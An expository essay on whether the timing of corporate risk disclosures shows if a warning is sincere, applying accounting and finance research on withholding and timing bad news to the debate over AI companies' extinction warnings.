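# What the timing of corporate risk disclosures reveals about the sincerity of the warning

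## Risk warnings, sincerity and what timing can show

A risk warning is a company's public statement that something it makes, does or faces may cause serious harm or loss. Examples include a drug maker's letter to doctors about a side effect, a passage on rising seas in an oil company's annual report, and a blog post in which an AI laboratory describes how its newest model broke into a test network. Companies have some freedom over when they publish these warnings, and researchers in accounting and finance have studied for decades how they use it. That research now has a new use in the debate over AI companies, some of whose executives and employees warn that AI could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, while the companies continue to build and sell it. Some people think these warnings are sincere, and others think they are a sales pitch. Both groups can cite timing as evidence.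 Skeptics might point out that a warning came in the week of a product launch, while those who believe it might point out that it came years before there was anything to sell.

Disclosing bad news normally hurts a company. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) modelled how managers who know more than the market about their firm's prospects decide what to reveal. In the model, share prices and investment respond more strongly to disclosed bad news than to good news, which fits the empirical evidence. Managers with a long-term stake in the firm still disclose extreme bad news, but withhold moderately bad news. If disclosure hurts, a company that discloses bad news anyway probably has a reason, and one obvious reason is that it believes the news.

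That reasoning is harder to apply when the bad news is "our product is dangerously powerful", because the warning is also praise for the product. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned with a widely read post. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argued that investors have put vast sums into AI, and that a technology that could end civilization sounds worth the money. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented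 investment. Critics call the practice "criti-hype", which Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, explains as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the technology.

### Voluntary and required disclosure

A voluntary disclosure is information a company releases without a legal duty to release it at that time. For example, if a company must report a loss in its annual report in March but chooses to announce it in January, the January announcement is voluntary, even though leaving the loss out of the March report would have been illegal.

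Securities law requires a prospectus or annual report to include risk factors, which are statements of possible harms to investors. Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it lists its risk factors in a registration document, the S-1, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The date of this list is not suspicious, because the law ties the list to the sale, so every company that files an S-1 describes its risks shortly before selling shares. The wording may still be informative, and so may the company's choice of when to go public.

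Most of what AI companies say about the dangers of AI is voluntary, and many large companies say nothing. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk. Those that had mostly named operational problems such as discrimination. Companies that experts held most responsible for dealing with a given risk were no more likely than others to mention it. Extinction warnings from AI laboratories are therefore unusual corporate behavior. Their rarity is only weak evidence against the idea that alarm about AI reliably benefits companies, because most of the thousand do not build advanced AI and have no powerful product to advertise by frightening people.

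### Belief, accuracy and gain

Arguments about AI warnings tend to confuse the questions of whether the speaker believes the warning, whether it is accurate, and whether the speaker gains by giving it. These questions can have any combination of answers.

A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is accurate or benefits the speaker. It is accurate if the danger is real and roughly as large and as likely as the speaker claims. Accuracy is hard to check when the warning is a probability. According to Jones, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. Even ten years without a catastrophe would do little to refute that figure. A warning serves the speaker's interest if it leaves the speaker better off than silence would have.

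Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorts the things people do with words, such as promising, ordering and asserting, partly by the state of mind each one expresses. An assertion expresses a belief, and a promise expresses an intention. Searle calls the expressed state the act's sincerity condition, and he stresses that even a liar expresses it. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions* groups unconditional warnings with assertions, so the sincerity of such a warning depends on whether the speaker believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, an insincere promise is still a promise, though a defective one, which the philosopher J. L. Austin classed as an "abuse". By the same reasoning, an insincere warning is still a warning. It looks exactly like a sincere one on the page, since both express the same belief, so people look for evidence outside the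 text, such as dates.

Searle treats the speaker's interests separately from the speaker's state of mind. On his account, boasting and complaining are both assertions that also relate to the speaker's own interests. A warning can therefore also be a boast. A researcher who says "our model frightens us" may be frightened and showing off at the same time.

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) distinguishes two virtues. Sincerity is saying what one believes, and Accuracy is taking care to believe what is true. Accuracy is therefore a quality of the inquirer, and a careful inquirer can still be wrong. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man who shouts that a bear is coming when it is actually an enemy in a bear suit. The man is sincere and careful, and his warning is false but still worth heeding. Jones's complaint against Coxon and Hubinger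 is largely that they offer no evidence, which is a charge of carelessness and leaves open whether they are sincere.

American securities law draws nearly the same line. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, said in documents for a 2005 share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later alleged that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued, as the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a statement of opinion does not become untrue merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong. But every such statement affirms one fact, that the speaker holds the belief, and is false if the speaker does not. Nobody contested Omnicare's sincerity, so that part of the investors' case failed.

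A warning can be sincere, accurate and profitable at once, which makes it hard to sort warnings into honest and self-serving ones. For example, a founder's company might build a model that can empty bank accounts. She has seen the test results and correctly believes the danger is serious. She says so in public a week before she meets investors, who conclude that a company with such a model must be far ahead of its rivals and pay more for its shares. Nobody could show that she lied by proving that she profited, or that she was disinterested by proving that the model is dangerous.

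### Why a motive refutes nothing

A motive for giving a warning can make the warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak, and he earns money if she believes him. His motive is a good reason for her to check the roof, but not to assume it is sound. If he says the same thing at every house on the street, his warning carries no information, and the chance of a leak is still whatever it is for a roof of that age.

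The same holds for the founder, and it shows what critics would have to establish. A warning is promotional if a company gives it because it benefits the company, and would have given it whether or not the speaker believed it. The second condition is harder to establish. The founder's warning was promotional if she would have announced a terrifying model whatever the tests showed, but not if she would have kept quiet after clean results, however much money the warning brought in. Critics therefore need evidence of what she would have done if the tests had come out clean, and a list of the benefits she received doesn't provide it.

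On this view, some of the critics do not contradict the people they criticize. Serazio grants that the risks can be real and calls the warnings part of the sell "intentional or not", which is a claim about their effect, not about whether the people giving them believe them. Seymour's claim about what insiders mean when they talk of extinction comes closer to a charge of insincerity and needs a different kind of evidence. SMC Spain's expert briefing *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) separately addresses what evidence lies behind the warnings, whether they are a marketing campaign, and whether financial interests lie behind calls to slow down.

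### Whose belief?

A company's beliefs are harder to identify than a founder's because its thousands of people may disagree. Coxon wrote as someone leaving Anthropic, and his post partly reported what other people in the industry think. Hubinger gave a number as a senior employee. Neither statement settles what Anthropic believes, and colleagues may think both men are wrong.

A workable definition is that a company believes a warning if the people with the authority to release the product and approve the statement believe it. Internal memos and decisions about budgets and releases are evidence of that belief. Where these people disagree, there may be no single answer, and it is better to report the disagreement than to attribute one belief to the company. Courts take a similar approach when they ask whether a company sincerely held an opinion it published.

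The date of a warning may reveal little about whether its writers believe it, because the researchers who write a warning often do not choose when it is published. A safety team may write a report sincerely, and a communications department may then hold it until launch day, when reporters are paying attention. In that case, the date reflects the communications department's choice, and it is evidence about the company's sincerity only to the extent that the executives who approved the text also influenced the schedule.

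### Four meanings of timing

People who say that a warning's timing is suspicious may have any of four things in mind.

1. *Disclosure lag*, the time between a company learning something and making it public. Measuring it takes two dates, and outsiders usually have only the second. The first tends to sit in internal files until a lawsuit or a leak brings it out.
2. *Hour and day of release.* A company can publish on a Tuesday morning, when reporters are at their desks, or late on a Friday.
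3. *Nearness to an incentive window*, a period, such as the weeks before a share sale, in which the company gains unusually from a particular kind of news. Which kind depends on the window. Before a share sale a company usually wants cheerful news, but a frightening demonstration of power might do as well.
4. *Order relative to rivals and regulators.* A company may speak before its competitors or after them, and may volunteer a danger or mention it once an official has started asking.

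A Friday-night release suggests that a company hopes nobody will notice the warning, whereas a company using the warning as promotion would want attention. A sincere warner wants attention too, so a Tuesday-morning release fits honesty and salesmanship about equally well. A long delay followed by a heavily publicized announcement looks worse, since a person who believes a danger is urgent would not ordinarily wait to disclose it. The company may still have an innocent reason for the delay, such as checking the result or fixing a flaw that criminals could have used.

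The order in which companies disclose a risk is the timing evidence that most easily misleads, because companies often move together. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tracked the AI harms that between 240 and 316 companies disclosed in their filings each quarter. If companies learn from whoever goes first, a newly disclosed risk should spread gradually. If they all react to a common event, they should start disclosing many risks at about the same time, regardless of when the first company mentioned each one. The data fit the second pattern. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm was 13% at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose to 46% two years later and 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Companies rarely began to disclose a risk after an incident of their own. Microsoft listed five types of AI risk in 2018, but before 2023 each of the five appeared in the filings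 of at most 5% of the companies.

Much of the field added AI to its filings in 2023, so the timing of any one company's disclosure that year is weak evidence of what its managers thought. ChatGPT had given companies new evidence about AI and made investors nervous at the same time, and either could have prompted a warning. Microsoft's early disclosure is stronger evidence because the company was not following a trend, although its legal department may just have been cautious.

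All four are facts about when a company spoke, and a company can often speak without giving anything up. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from a speaker who did not hold the belief or intention it conveys. Giving up revenue by shelving a finished product may be an example. A company gives up very little by choosing a date well, so the timing of a warning is likely to be modest evidence of sincerity at best.

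### How far a date should move the odds

Probability theory gives a rule for how modest. It works with odds, which are a probability written as a ratio: a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. Start with the odds that a warning is sincere before looking at its date, judging by the company's record and whatever else one knows. Then ask how probable that date is if the warning is sincere, and divide by how probable it is if the warning is promotional. The result is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

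posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 favors sincerity, a ratio below 1 favors promotion, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the date is not evidence either way. A warning can be both sincere and promotional if the speaker believes it but would have given it even without believing it. Because the question is about belief, the calculations below count such warnings as sincere and treat all others as promotional.

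Suppose 70% of promotional warnings and 60% of sincere ones come within two weeks of a product launch, and a company issues a warning three days after a launch. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.70, or about 0.86. Someone who began at even odds that the warning was sincere should now put the probability at about 46%, a drop of four percentage points. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 warnings of each kind, 70 promotional and 60 sincere ones would come near a launch, and 60 out of 130 is about 46%.

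Judging sincerity from timing requires knowing what share of sincere warnings come near launches, as well as the 70% figure for promotional ones. If only 10% of sincere warnings came near launches, the ratio would be one seventh, and a launch-week warning would lower an even chance of sincerity to about 12.5%. Adding more examples doesn't help much. Under the original figures, five launch-week warnings from one company would lower an even chance to about 32% if the company chose each date independently, but a company that publishes a safety report with every new model has made only one choice about timing.

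The figure for sincere warnings is probably high, for two reasons. A laboratory tests a model most intensively in the weeks before release, so that is when its staff get new evidence about what the model can do and how dangerous it is. Release also exposes the public to any danger the model poses, so a person who believed in that danger would want to speak then.

Outsiders with no launch to promote have also issued warnings around product launches. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) describes fears of lost control and the end of civilization that surfaced periodically after ChatGPT came out. Its examples include the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, is a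 poor example of a disinterested outsider because he started an AI company that same year, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed and had no rival model to sell.

A launch is a bad test of sincerity because it gives a company both new evidence of risk and a new incentive to warn about it. Warnings are more informative when only one of these is present. A laboratory that warns about a model it has no plans to sell is acting on evidence without the usual incentive. If a laboratory instead becomes more alarmed in the weeks before a share sale, with no new finding to report, only the incentive explains the timing.

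## Why companies hold bad news back

Whether a company has warned suspiciously early or late depends on when its incentives would have led it to speak. Economists have worked out those incentives in detail for ordinary bad news, such as falling sales. They began by arguing that a company can't gain by hiding bad news, because investors will assume the worst if it says nothing.

### Unraveling

*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) traces this "unraveling" argument to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom around 1980. Suppose a company's shares are equally likely to be worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 dollars, and only the manager knows which. She wants the highest possible share price. She can stay silent, but she can't lie, because investors can check anything she discloses.

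If every manager in this position stayed silent, investors would pay the average value, 30 dollars a share. Managers whose shares are worth 40 or 50 dollars would therefore disclose. Investors would then know that a silent company's shares are worth at most 30 dollars and would pay less than that, which gives a manager whose shares are worth 30 a reason to disclose too.

| Round | Values still silent | Price of a silent company | Who gains by disclosing |
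|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | nobody |

Only the worst company stays silent, and it gains nothing, because investors already price it at 10.

The argument assumes that investors know the manager is informed, that disclosure costs nothing, and that investors can verify what she discloses. The last assumption limits how far the argument applies to warnings about AI. Outsiders may be able to check a laboratory's report that its model broke into a test network, but they can't verify an executive's estimate of the chance of human extinction, so investors have no reason to assume the worst about an executive who gives no estimate.

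### How silence survives

Real companies withhold a lot of bad news, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail. Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) dropped the assumption that investors know the manager has news. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

Take 100 companies like the one above, and suppose that only half of the managers know what their shares are worth. The 50 companies with uninformed managers are worth 30 on average, and their managers have nothing to disclose. Among the other 50 there are ten companies at each value. If the informed managers at 10 and 20 stay silent, 70 companies are silent in all, and their average value is

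(50 × 30 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 20) ÷ 70 = 25.7.

Investors therefore pay 25.7 dollars for a silent company's shares. A manager whose shares are worth 20 dollars stays silent to get that higher price, while a manager whose shares are worth 30 discloses, so the unraveling stops before every informed manager has disclosed. Managers hide less when investors are more certain that managers have information. If 90 of the 100 managers were informed, a silent company's shares would fetch only about 17 dollars, and the manager at 20 would disclose too.

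In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a model of this type to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, and that 24% of silent managers know something. If that is right, most silent managers have nothing to tell. Outsiders judging an AI laboratory often can't tell whether its silence means it has nothing to report, because they don't know whether it has run a particular safety test.

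In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure does a company no harm. For example, competitors may learn something useful from it. A company may also commit itself to more disclosure than it wants. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) found in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* that executives try not to set a disclosure precedent that will be hard to maintain.

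Suppose all the managers are informed again, but disclosure costs 12 dollars a share. If everyone stayed silent, every company would trade at 30 dollars, so the manager at 50 discloses and is left with 38 after the cost. The price of a silent company falls to 25, and the manager at 40, who would be left with 28, discloses too. The price then falls to 20. The manager at 30 would be left with only 18 if she disclosed, so she stays silent, as do those at 20 and 10. Investors know that all three are hiding something but can't tell them apart. Silence may mean that the news is only mediocre and not worth the cost of announcing.

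### Choosing the moment

Some disclosure models give the manager one chance to speak, but in practice she can wait. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) studied a manager who expects public news about her market and can disclose before or after it arrives. She can't take a disclosure back, so waiting has value. If the public news is good and she has stayed silent, her company's share price may rise above what her own information would justify. If the news is bad, she can still disclose afterwards. Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" before the public news, when companies volunteer nothing.

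Bad public news prompts managers to disclose bad news they had been holding back. In the example with 100 companies, the manager whose company was worth 20 stayed silent because silent companies sold for 25.7. Suppose an industry slump cuts that price to 18, while her figures still support a value of 20. She now gains by publishing the figures she had been hiding. Other managers make the same calculation on the same day, so their disclosures cluster. Good public news raises the price of silent companies, which gives managers more reason to stay silent.

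In Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), DeMarzo, one of the model's creators, said that companies also benefit from being able to blame outside conditions for their problems. But a slump damages companies as well as making them more willing to disclose bad news, so a wave of bad announcements doesn't prove that managers had been withholding the news. The same doubt applies to the wave of AI risk disclosures after the release of ChatGPT.

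Kasznik and Kremer (2014), in *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts*, found evidence that companies do take advantage of public news. In 21,843 earnings forecasts from 1995 to 2007, bad-news forecasts, but not good-news ones, were more frequent on days when the US government published employment figures or the Federal Reserve announced interest rates. This is not a direct test of the waiting model, because companies know these dates in advance and the increase covers release days in general, not just those with bad economic news. The pattern was stronger among companies at high risk of a lawsuit. One explanation is that when the whole market moves, shareholders struggle to prove how much of a price fall the company's own news caused.

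Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) showed that investors can rationally think better of a company that discloses later, so a late disclosure isn't always a reason to suspect guilt. The manager in their model may learn two facts about her company, each on either of two dates. If she discloses only one, investors wonder whether she is hiding the other. When she discloses on the first date, she may already have known the second fact and found it not quite good enough to publish. If she waits until the second date, investors can rule out some of those cases, because she would have published a moderately good second fact on the first date had she known it then. They become more confident that she doesn't know it, and they pay more for the shares.

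The result depends on the manager having a second fact to hide and learning each fact at a random time. It also concerns how investors should value the company, but a patient taking a dangerous drug is worse off for every month of delay, whatever investors conclude.

### Inferring delay from share prices

Researchers rarely know when a manager learned something, so they can't measure disclosure lags directly. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for delay in share prices instead. If managers let good news leak out as it arrives but store bad news until there is too much to hold, prices should fall more on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. For example, four pieces of good news, each worth 1% of the share price, might raise the price by 1% on four separate days, with only the last rise coming at the official announcement. Four stored pieces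 of bad news would cause a 4% fall when the company announced them together. They found this asymmetry in American data and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues (2024), in *Do managers really disclose bad news early?*, ran the same test in Japan and got the opposite result. They examined 18,053 revisions to companies' profit forecasts between 2009 and 2022 and measured the abnormal return over the five days around each one. The abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the wider market does not explain. Shares rose 3.8% on upward revisions and fell only 2.6% on downward ones.

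Iwasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to regulation. Forecasts are voluntary in the United States, but stock exchange rules lead almost every listed Japanese company to publish them. A company must also announce a revision if it expects profit to change by 30% or more, or sales by 10% or more. Japanese companies therefore have less room to hide bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. The American samples include only companies that chose to forecast, which may not be typical.

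The Japanese result has weaknesses of its own. The gap between rises and falls shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.3 once the researchers allowed for the size of each revision. Japanese managers also tend to start the year with optimistic forecasts. Investors who know this will already expect a downgrade and react mildly when it comes, however long the manager has withheld it.

The same problem affects the American result, because prices can fall more on bad news than they rise on good news even if managers delay neither. Investors may find bad news more believable. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, used managers' incentives to predict how biased each forecast would be. The market's immediate response varied with the predicted bias in good-news forecasts but not in bad-news ones. If investors discount a cheerful forecast from a manager with a motive to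 exaggerate but accept a gloomy one without adjustment, good news will move prices less even when managers release both kinds promptly. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan's model produces a similar asymmetry without any stockpiling of bad news, because bad news also changes how much a company invests.

*Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* compares how much of a quarter's news reached investors through the compulsory earnings report with how much came from other sources. The report's share was larger in bad quarters, particularly when managers had not volunteered the news. This is what one would expect if managers held bad news back until they had to report it. The result supports the American finding without comparing the sizes of rises and falls.

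### What short sellers know

Researchers can also detect hidden bad news by finding outsiders who have probably learned it. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they have a strong motive to look for trouble. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used unusually heavy short selling as a stand-in for bad news that managers know privately. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* explains this choice by citing earlier studies, which found that managers and short sellers know many of the same things.

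Bao and colleagues, who used short selling as a sign of hidden trouble, found that companies with more trouble published less bad news, the opposite of what we would expect if managers were forthcoming. This was true both of earnings guidance and of the filings that American companies make between regular reports. The tendency was weaker where lawsuits were a greater threat and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. But short sellers can be wrong, and a company's silence might attract them, so the correlation alone doesn't show that managers were hiding anything.

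An experiment by the American securities regulator gives better evidence about cause. From May 2005, the regulator lifted certain restrictions on short selling for 986 companies, picking every third company from lists ranked by trading volume. Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Short Selling and Firms' Disclosure of Bad News*, compared these companies with the rest. The 986 companies became about 5% more likely to issue bad-news forecasts and issued them about two days earlier on average, but showed no such increase in good-news forecasts.

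Short sellers make silence less useful, because some of the bad news reaches the share price anyway and investors become more suspicious. Under this pressure, companies published bad news two days sooner, which means they had not been publishing it as soon as they knew it. The change was small, though, and came mostly from companies that already issued forecasts often. Li (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior*, found that companies also responded by making annual reports containing bad news harder to read.

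### Managers' jobs and pay

The person who decides when to publish bad news may lose more from it than the company does. A chief executive who reports a bad quarter might be fired for it, but if she waits, the company may win a contract that offsets the loss. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes a study by Stephen Baginski and three colleagues, who found that chief executives stopped delaying bad news relative to good news if their contracts promised enough severance pay. The package had to be above the median, which was about $8 million, or nine times a typical chief executive's yearly salary. Companies that promise so much may differ in other ways from those that don't. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* reports that severance pay has less effect on managers who would lose a great deal, financially or otherwise,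 by leaving.

*Managers' Career Concerns and Asymmetric Disclosure of Bad Versus Good News* (Ali, Li and Zhang, 2018) finds that managers withheld more bad news after courts in some American states adopted a doctrine that makes it harder for managers to join or found a rival company. Individual companies did not choose this change, which made losing a job worse for managers because it was harder to take another in the same industry.

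CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (2022) reports that companies forecast their earnings less often as they get closer to financial failure. Their managers may expect to leave before anyone punishes them for withholding information.

Chief executives seem more willing to disclose bad news when they must wait longer for their pay. *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* (Cheng, Cho and Kim, 2017) measured the average time before chief executives' pay fully belonged to them. Across 7,536 company-years between 2006 and 2010, those with longer waits were more likely to issue bad-news forecasts. An executive who can't sell her shares for four years has less to fear from a price drop this month. The effect was stronger in industries where lawsuits were rare and managers had less reason to speak up.

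### Lawsuits and early warnings

Fear of being sued can push managers to disclose bad news sooner. American shareholders often sue after a sudden fall in the share price, arguing that managers knew of the trouble and concealed it. A manager who warns early weakens that argument and may also make the price fall less abruptly.

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, studied 93 companies listed on the NASDAQ between 1981 and 1990. Companies warned of very bad earnings news in advance 25% of the time, but announced very good news early only 6% of the time. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits. Good news usually came as a figure or range for the year's earnings per share, and bad news as a statement in words about the current quarter.

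These results are compatible with the evidence of delay, because the same 25% means that three quarters of the companies with very bad news said nothing in advance. Billings and Cedergren (2015), in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, found much the same in a sample of 107,307 quarterly earnings announcements from the decade after October 2000. Of the companies that would disappoint investors the following quarter, 74% gave no warning. Even among those that had recently been issuing forecasts, 52% were silent. Some of these managers probably didn't know yet, though the researchers could not see when the news reached them. But ignorance does not easily explain why companies were less likely to warn when their managers sold more of their own shares in the two weeks after the current quarter's results.

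Kasznik and Kremer point out that earnings forecasts are only part of what companies disclose. A manager may warn about poor earnings because the compulsory report will reveal them within weeks, but keep quiet about a problem that no scheduled report will reveal. Many product dangers are problems of this kind, so the record on earnings may make companies look more forthcoming about safety than they are.

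It is harder to establish whether early warnings prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found more voluntary disclosures in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters. He argued that managers have more reason to disclose news early when it is worse, and that very bad news leads to lawsuits anyway. Early disclosure did appear to make settlements cheaper.

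IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) reports a much larger effect. Companies that waited until the last weeks of a quarter to reveal disappointing earnings were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than companies that did so in the first weeks. One of the researchers, Dain Donelson, acknowledged that they couldn't observe when each company got the bad news. Some of the late companies may have learned late, and some may have had worse news. Billings and Cedergren compared sued companies with similar ones that hadn't been sued, and accounted for whether managers had been selling shares. They found that warning still reduced the risk of a lawsuit, and that staying silent while managers sold shares increased it most.

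### When an early warning is informative

Most companies with bad news wait to disclose it unless a lawsuit, a likely leak or a slump in the market gives them a reason to speak. A company that publishes bad news before it has any of these reasons therefore probably believes what it is telling investors. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how rarely a company would announce such news without believing it.

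Suppose 26% of companies that believe they have serious bad news volunteer it, in line with the 74% silence that Billings and Cedergren found. Suppose also that only 1% of companies without that belief would issue such a warning. A voluntary warning would then be strong evidence that a company believes the news, multiplying the odds by 26. Silence would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, multiplying the odds by 74/99, or about 0.75, because most companies that believe the news also stay silent.

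The 1% is plausible only if the news is bad for the company. In the unraveling example, "bad" news is whatever brings a lower share price than silence does, however alarming it sounds. If investors would pay 30 dollars for a share in a silent AI laboratory and 40 for a share in one that announces a dangerously capable model, the theory predicts a prompt announcement whether or not the laboratory believes in the danger. The 1% might then be closer to 26%, and the warning would hardly change the odds. To infer anything from an early warning, one needs to know whether the executives who approved it expected to lose money, customers or freedom to operate as a result.

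## Releasing bad news when few people are watching

A company that has chosen to publish bad news, or is legally required to, can still pick a time when few people will notice. Researchers have mostly studied this in the earnings announcements of American companies, which must report their profits every quarter but have some choice of day and hour. According to conventional wisdom, the worst results come out on Fridays or after the stock market closes at 4 p.m.

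Managers usually know the results when they schedule an earnings announcement. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) notes that most companies close their books within ten days of the quarter's end. The typical company chooses its announcement date a few days after that, about two weeks in advance.

### What a hiding strategy needs

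In their view, hiding bad news this way requires three conditions. Companies must change their release times fairly often, because otherwise a move to a quiet slot would itself attract attention. Managers must be able to predict when attention will rise and fall. And worse news must come out at the quiet times. The researchers tested these conditions on 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011, using only those for which at least two databases agreed on the timing.

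Companies often change their release times. Within a year, 81.6% changed weekday at least once, and about a quarter switched between reporting before, during and after trading hours. Only 7.6% of announcements came on a Friday, but 51.4% of companies used a Friday at least once. Most changes probably have ordinary causes, such as a clash in the chief executive's diary, and these make the occasional deliberate one harder to spot.

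The researchers measured attention in four ways. They counted news articles about the results in the first 24 hours, timed how quickly analysts updated their forecasts, and tracked downloads of company filings from the regulator's website and Google searches for the company's stock symbol. They measured how bad the news was by taking the difference between actual profit per share and analysts' forecasts, then dividing it by the share price. The last column of the table converts that difference into cents for a $50 share. All the figures adjust for lasting differences between companies.

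| Release time | News articles | Speed of analysts | Filing downloads | Google searches | Profit relative to forecast, $50 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After hours, compared with earlier in the day | 7% fewer | 7% slower | 19% fewer | no clear difference | 3.5 cents worse |
| Busiest reporting days, compared with the quietest | 12% fewer | 4% slower | 30% fewer | 2% fewer | about 5 cents worse |
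| Friday, compared with other weekdays | no clear difference | no clear difference | about 15% more | no clear difference | 9.5 cents worse |

After-hours and busy-day releases meet all three conditions, though the news in them differs only modestly from news released at other times. The paper describes Friday's earnings surprises as 190% lower, but that is relative to an average surprise of only minus 0.1% of the share price.

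News announced on Fridays is the worst on average, yet attention is no lower on Fridays and is higher by one measure. The researchers suggest that managers are mistaken about Fridays or choose them for some other reason. Investors seem to have noticed the pattern. When a company scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its shares fell by about 0.28% relative to the market over the three days around the scheduling notice, before anyone outside the company had seen the results. A manager who chooses Friday to hide bad news may be alerting investors to it. Shares showed no such immediate fall when companies scheduled announcements for after hours or a busy day.

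### Inferring inattention from share prices

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, concluded that investors pay less attention on Fridays. They reasoned that if the coming weekend distracts investors, share prices should respond weakly at first and catch up later. In 143,583 announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, they compared companies whose results were far better than expected with companies whose results were far worse. By the end of the next trading day, the gap in returns between the two groups was about 15% smaller for Friday announcements than for those on other weekdays, but the gap that opened over the following months was about 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was 8% lower.

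If that is right, a manager who cares mainly about this week's share price should save bad news for a Friday. *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, an earlier version of the paper, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of forecasts.

But share prices measure attention only indirectly. As deHaan and colleagues point out, computer algorithms do most of the trading and are unlikely to be distracted by the weekend. The response might also be weak because of the kinds of companies that announce on Fridays.

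*Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) describes how Vedrashko, Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin tested whether Friday itself explains the weaker market response to Friday announcements. They examined earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and sales of new shares. For each type, they compared companies that had ever made such an announcement on a Friday with those that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. The market responded less to the Friday users on every day of the week, whereas the two groups should have looked alike from Monday to Thursday if Friday itself were the cause. Among the Friday users, the market responded no differently to Friday announcements than to those made on other days.

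A simple example shows how the illusion arises. Suppose 100 companies have shares that move 2% on any announcement, and another 100 have shares that move 4%. The first group makes a quarter of its announcements on Fridays, and the second group makes none. If each company announces once, the average Friday movement is 2%, and the average on other days is

(75 × 2% + 100 × 4%) ÷ 175 = 3.1%.

Friday announcements appear to get a response more than a third weaker, although no company's shares respond any less on a Friday.

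DellaVigna and Pollet knew that companies announcing on Fridays might be different, so they repeated their analysis on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. In this group, Friday announcements weakened the immediate response by less, as selection would predict, but the extra delayed response grew, which selection doesn't obviously explain. Their evidence for distraction is weaker than it first looked, but Vedrashko's test doesn't refute all of it.

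### Comparing a company with itself

Selection can also make companies appear to be hiding bad news. If struggling companies usually report on Fridays, Friday's news will be worse on average even if no manager has ever moved a date. To establish hiding, researchers need evidence that the same company moves its report to a time when fewer people are watching when its news is bad.

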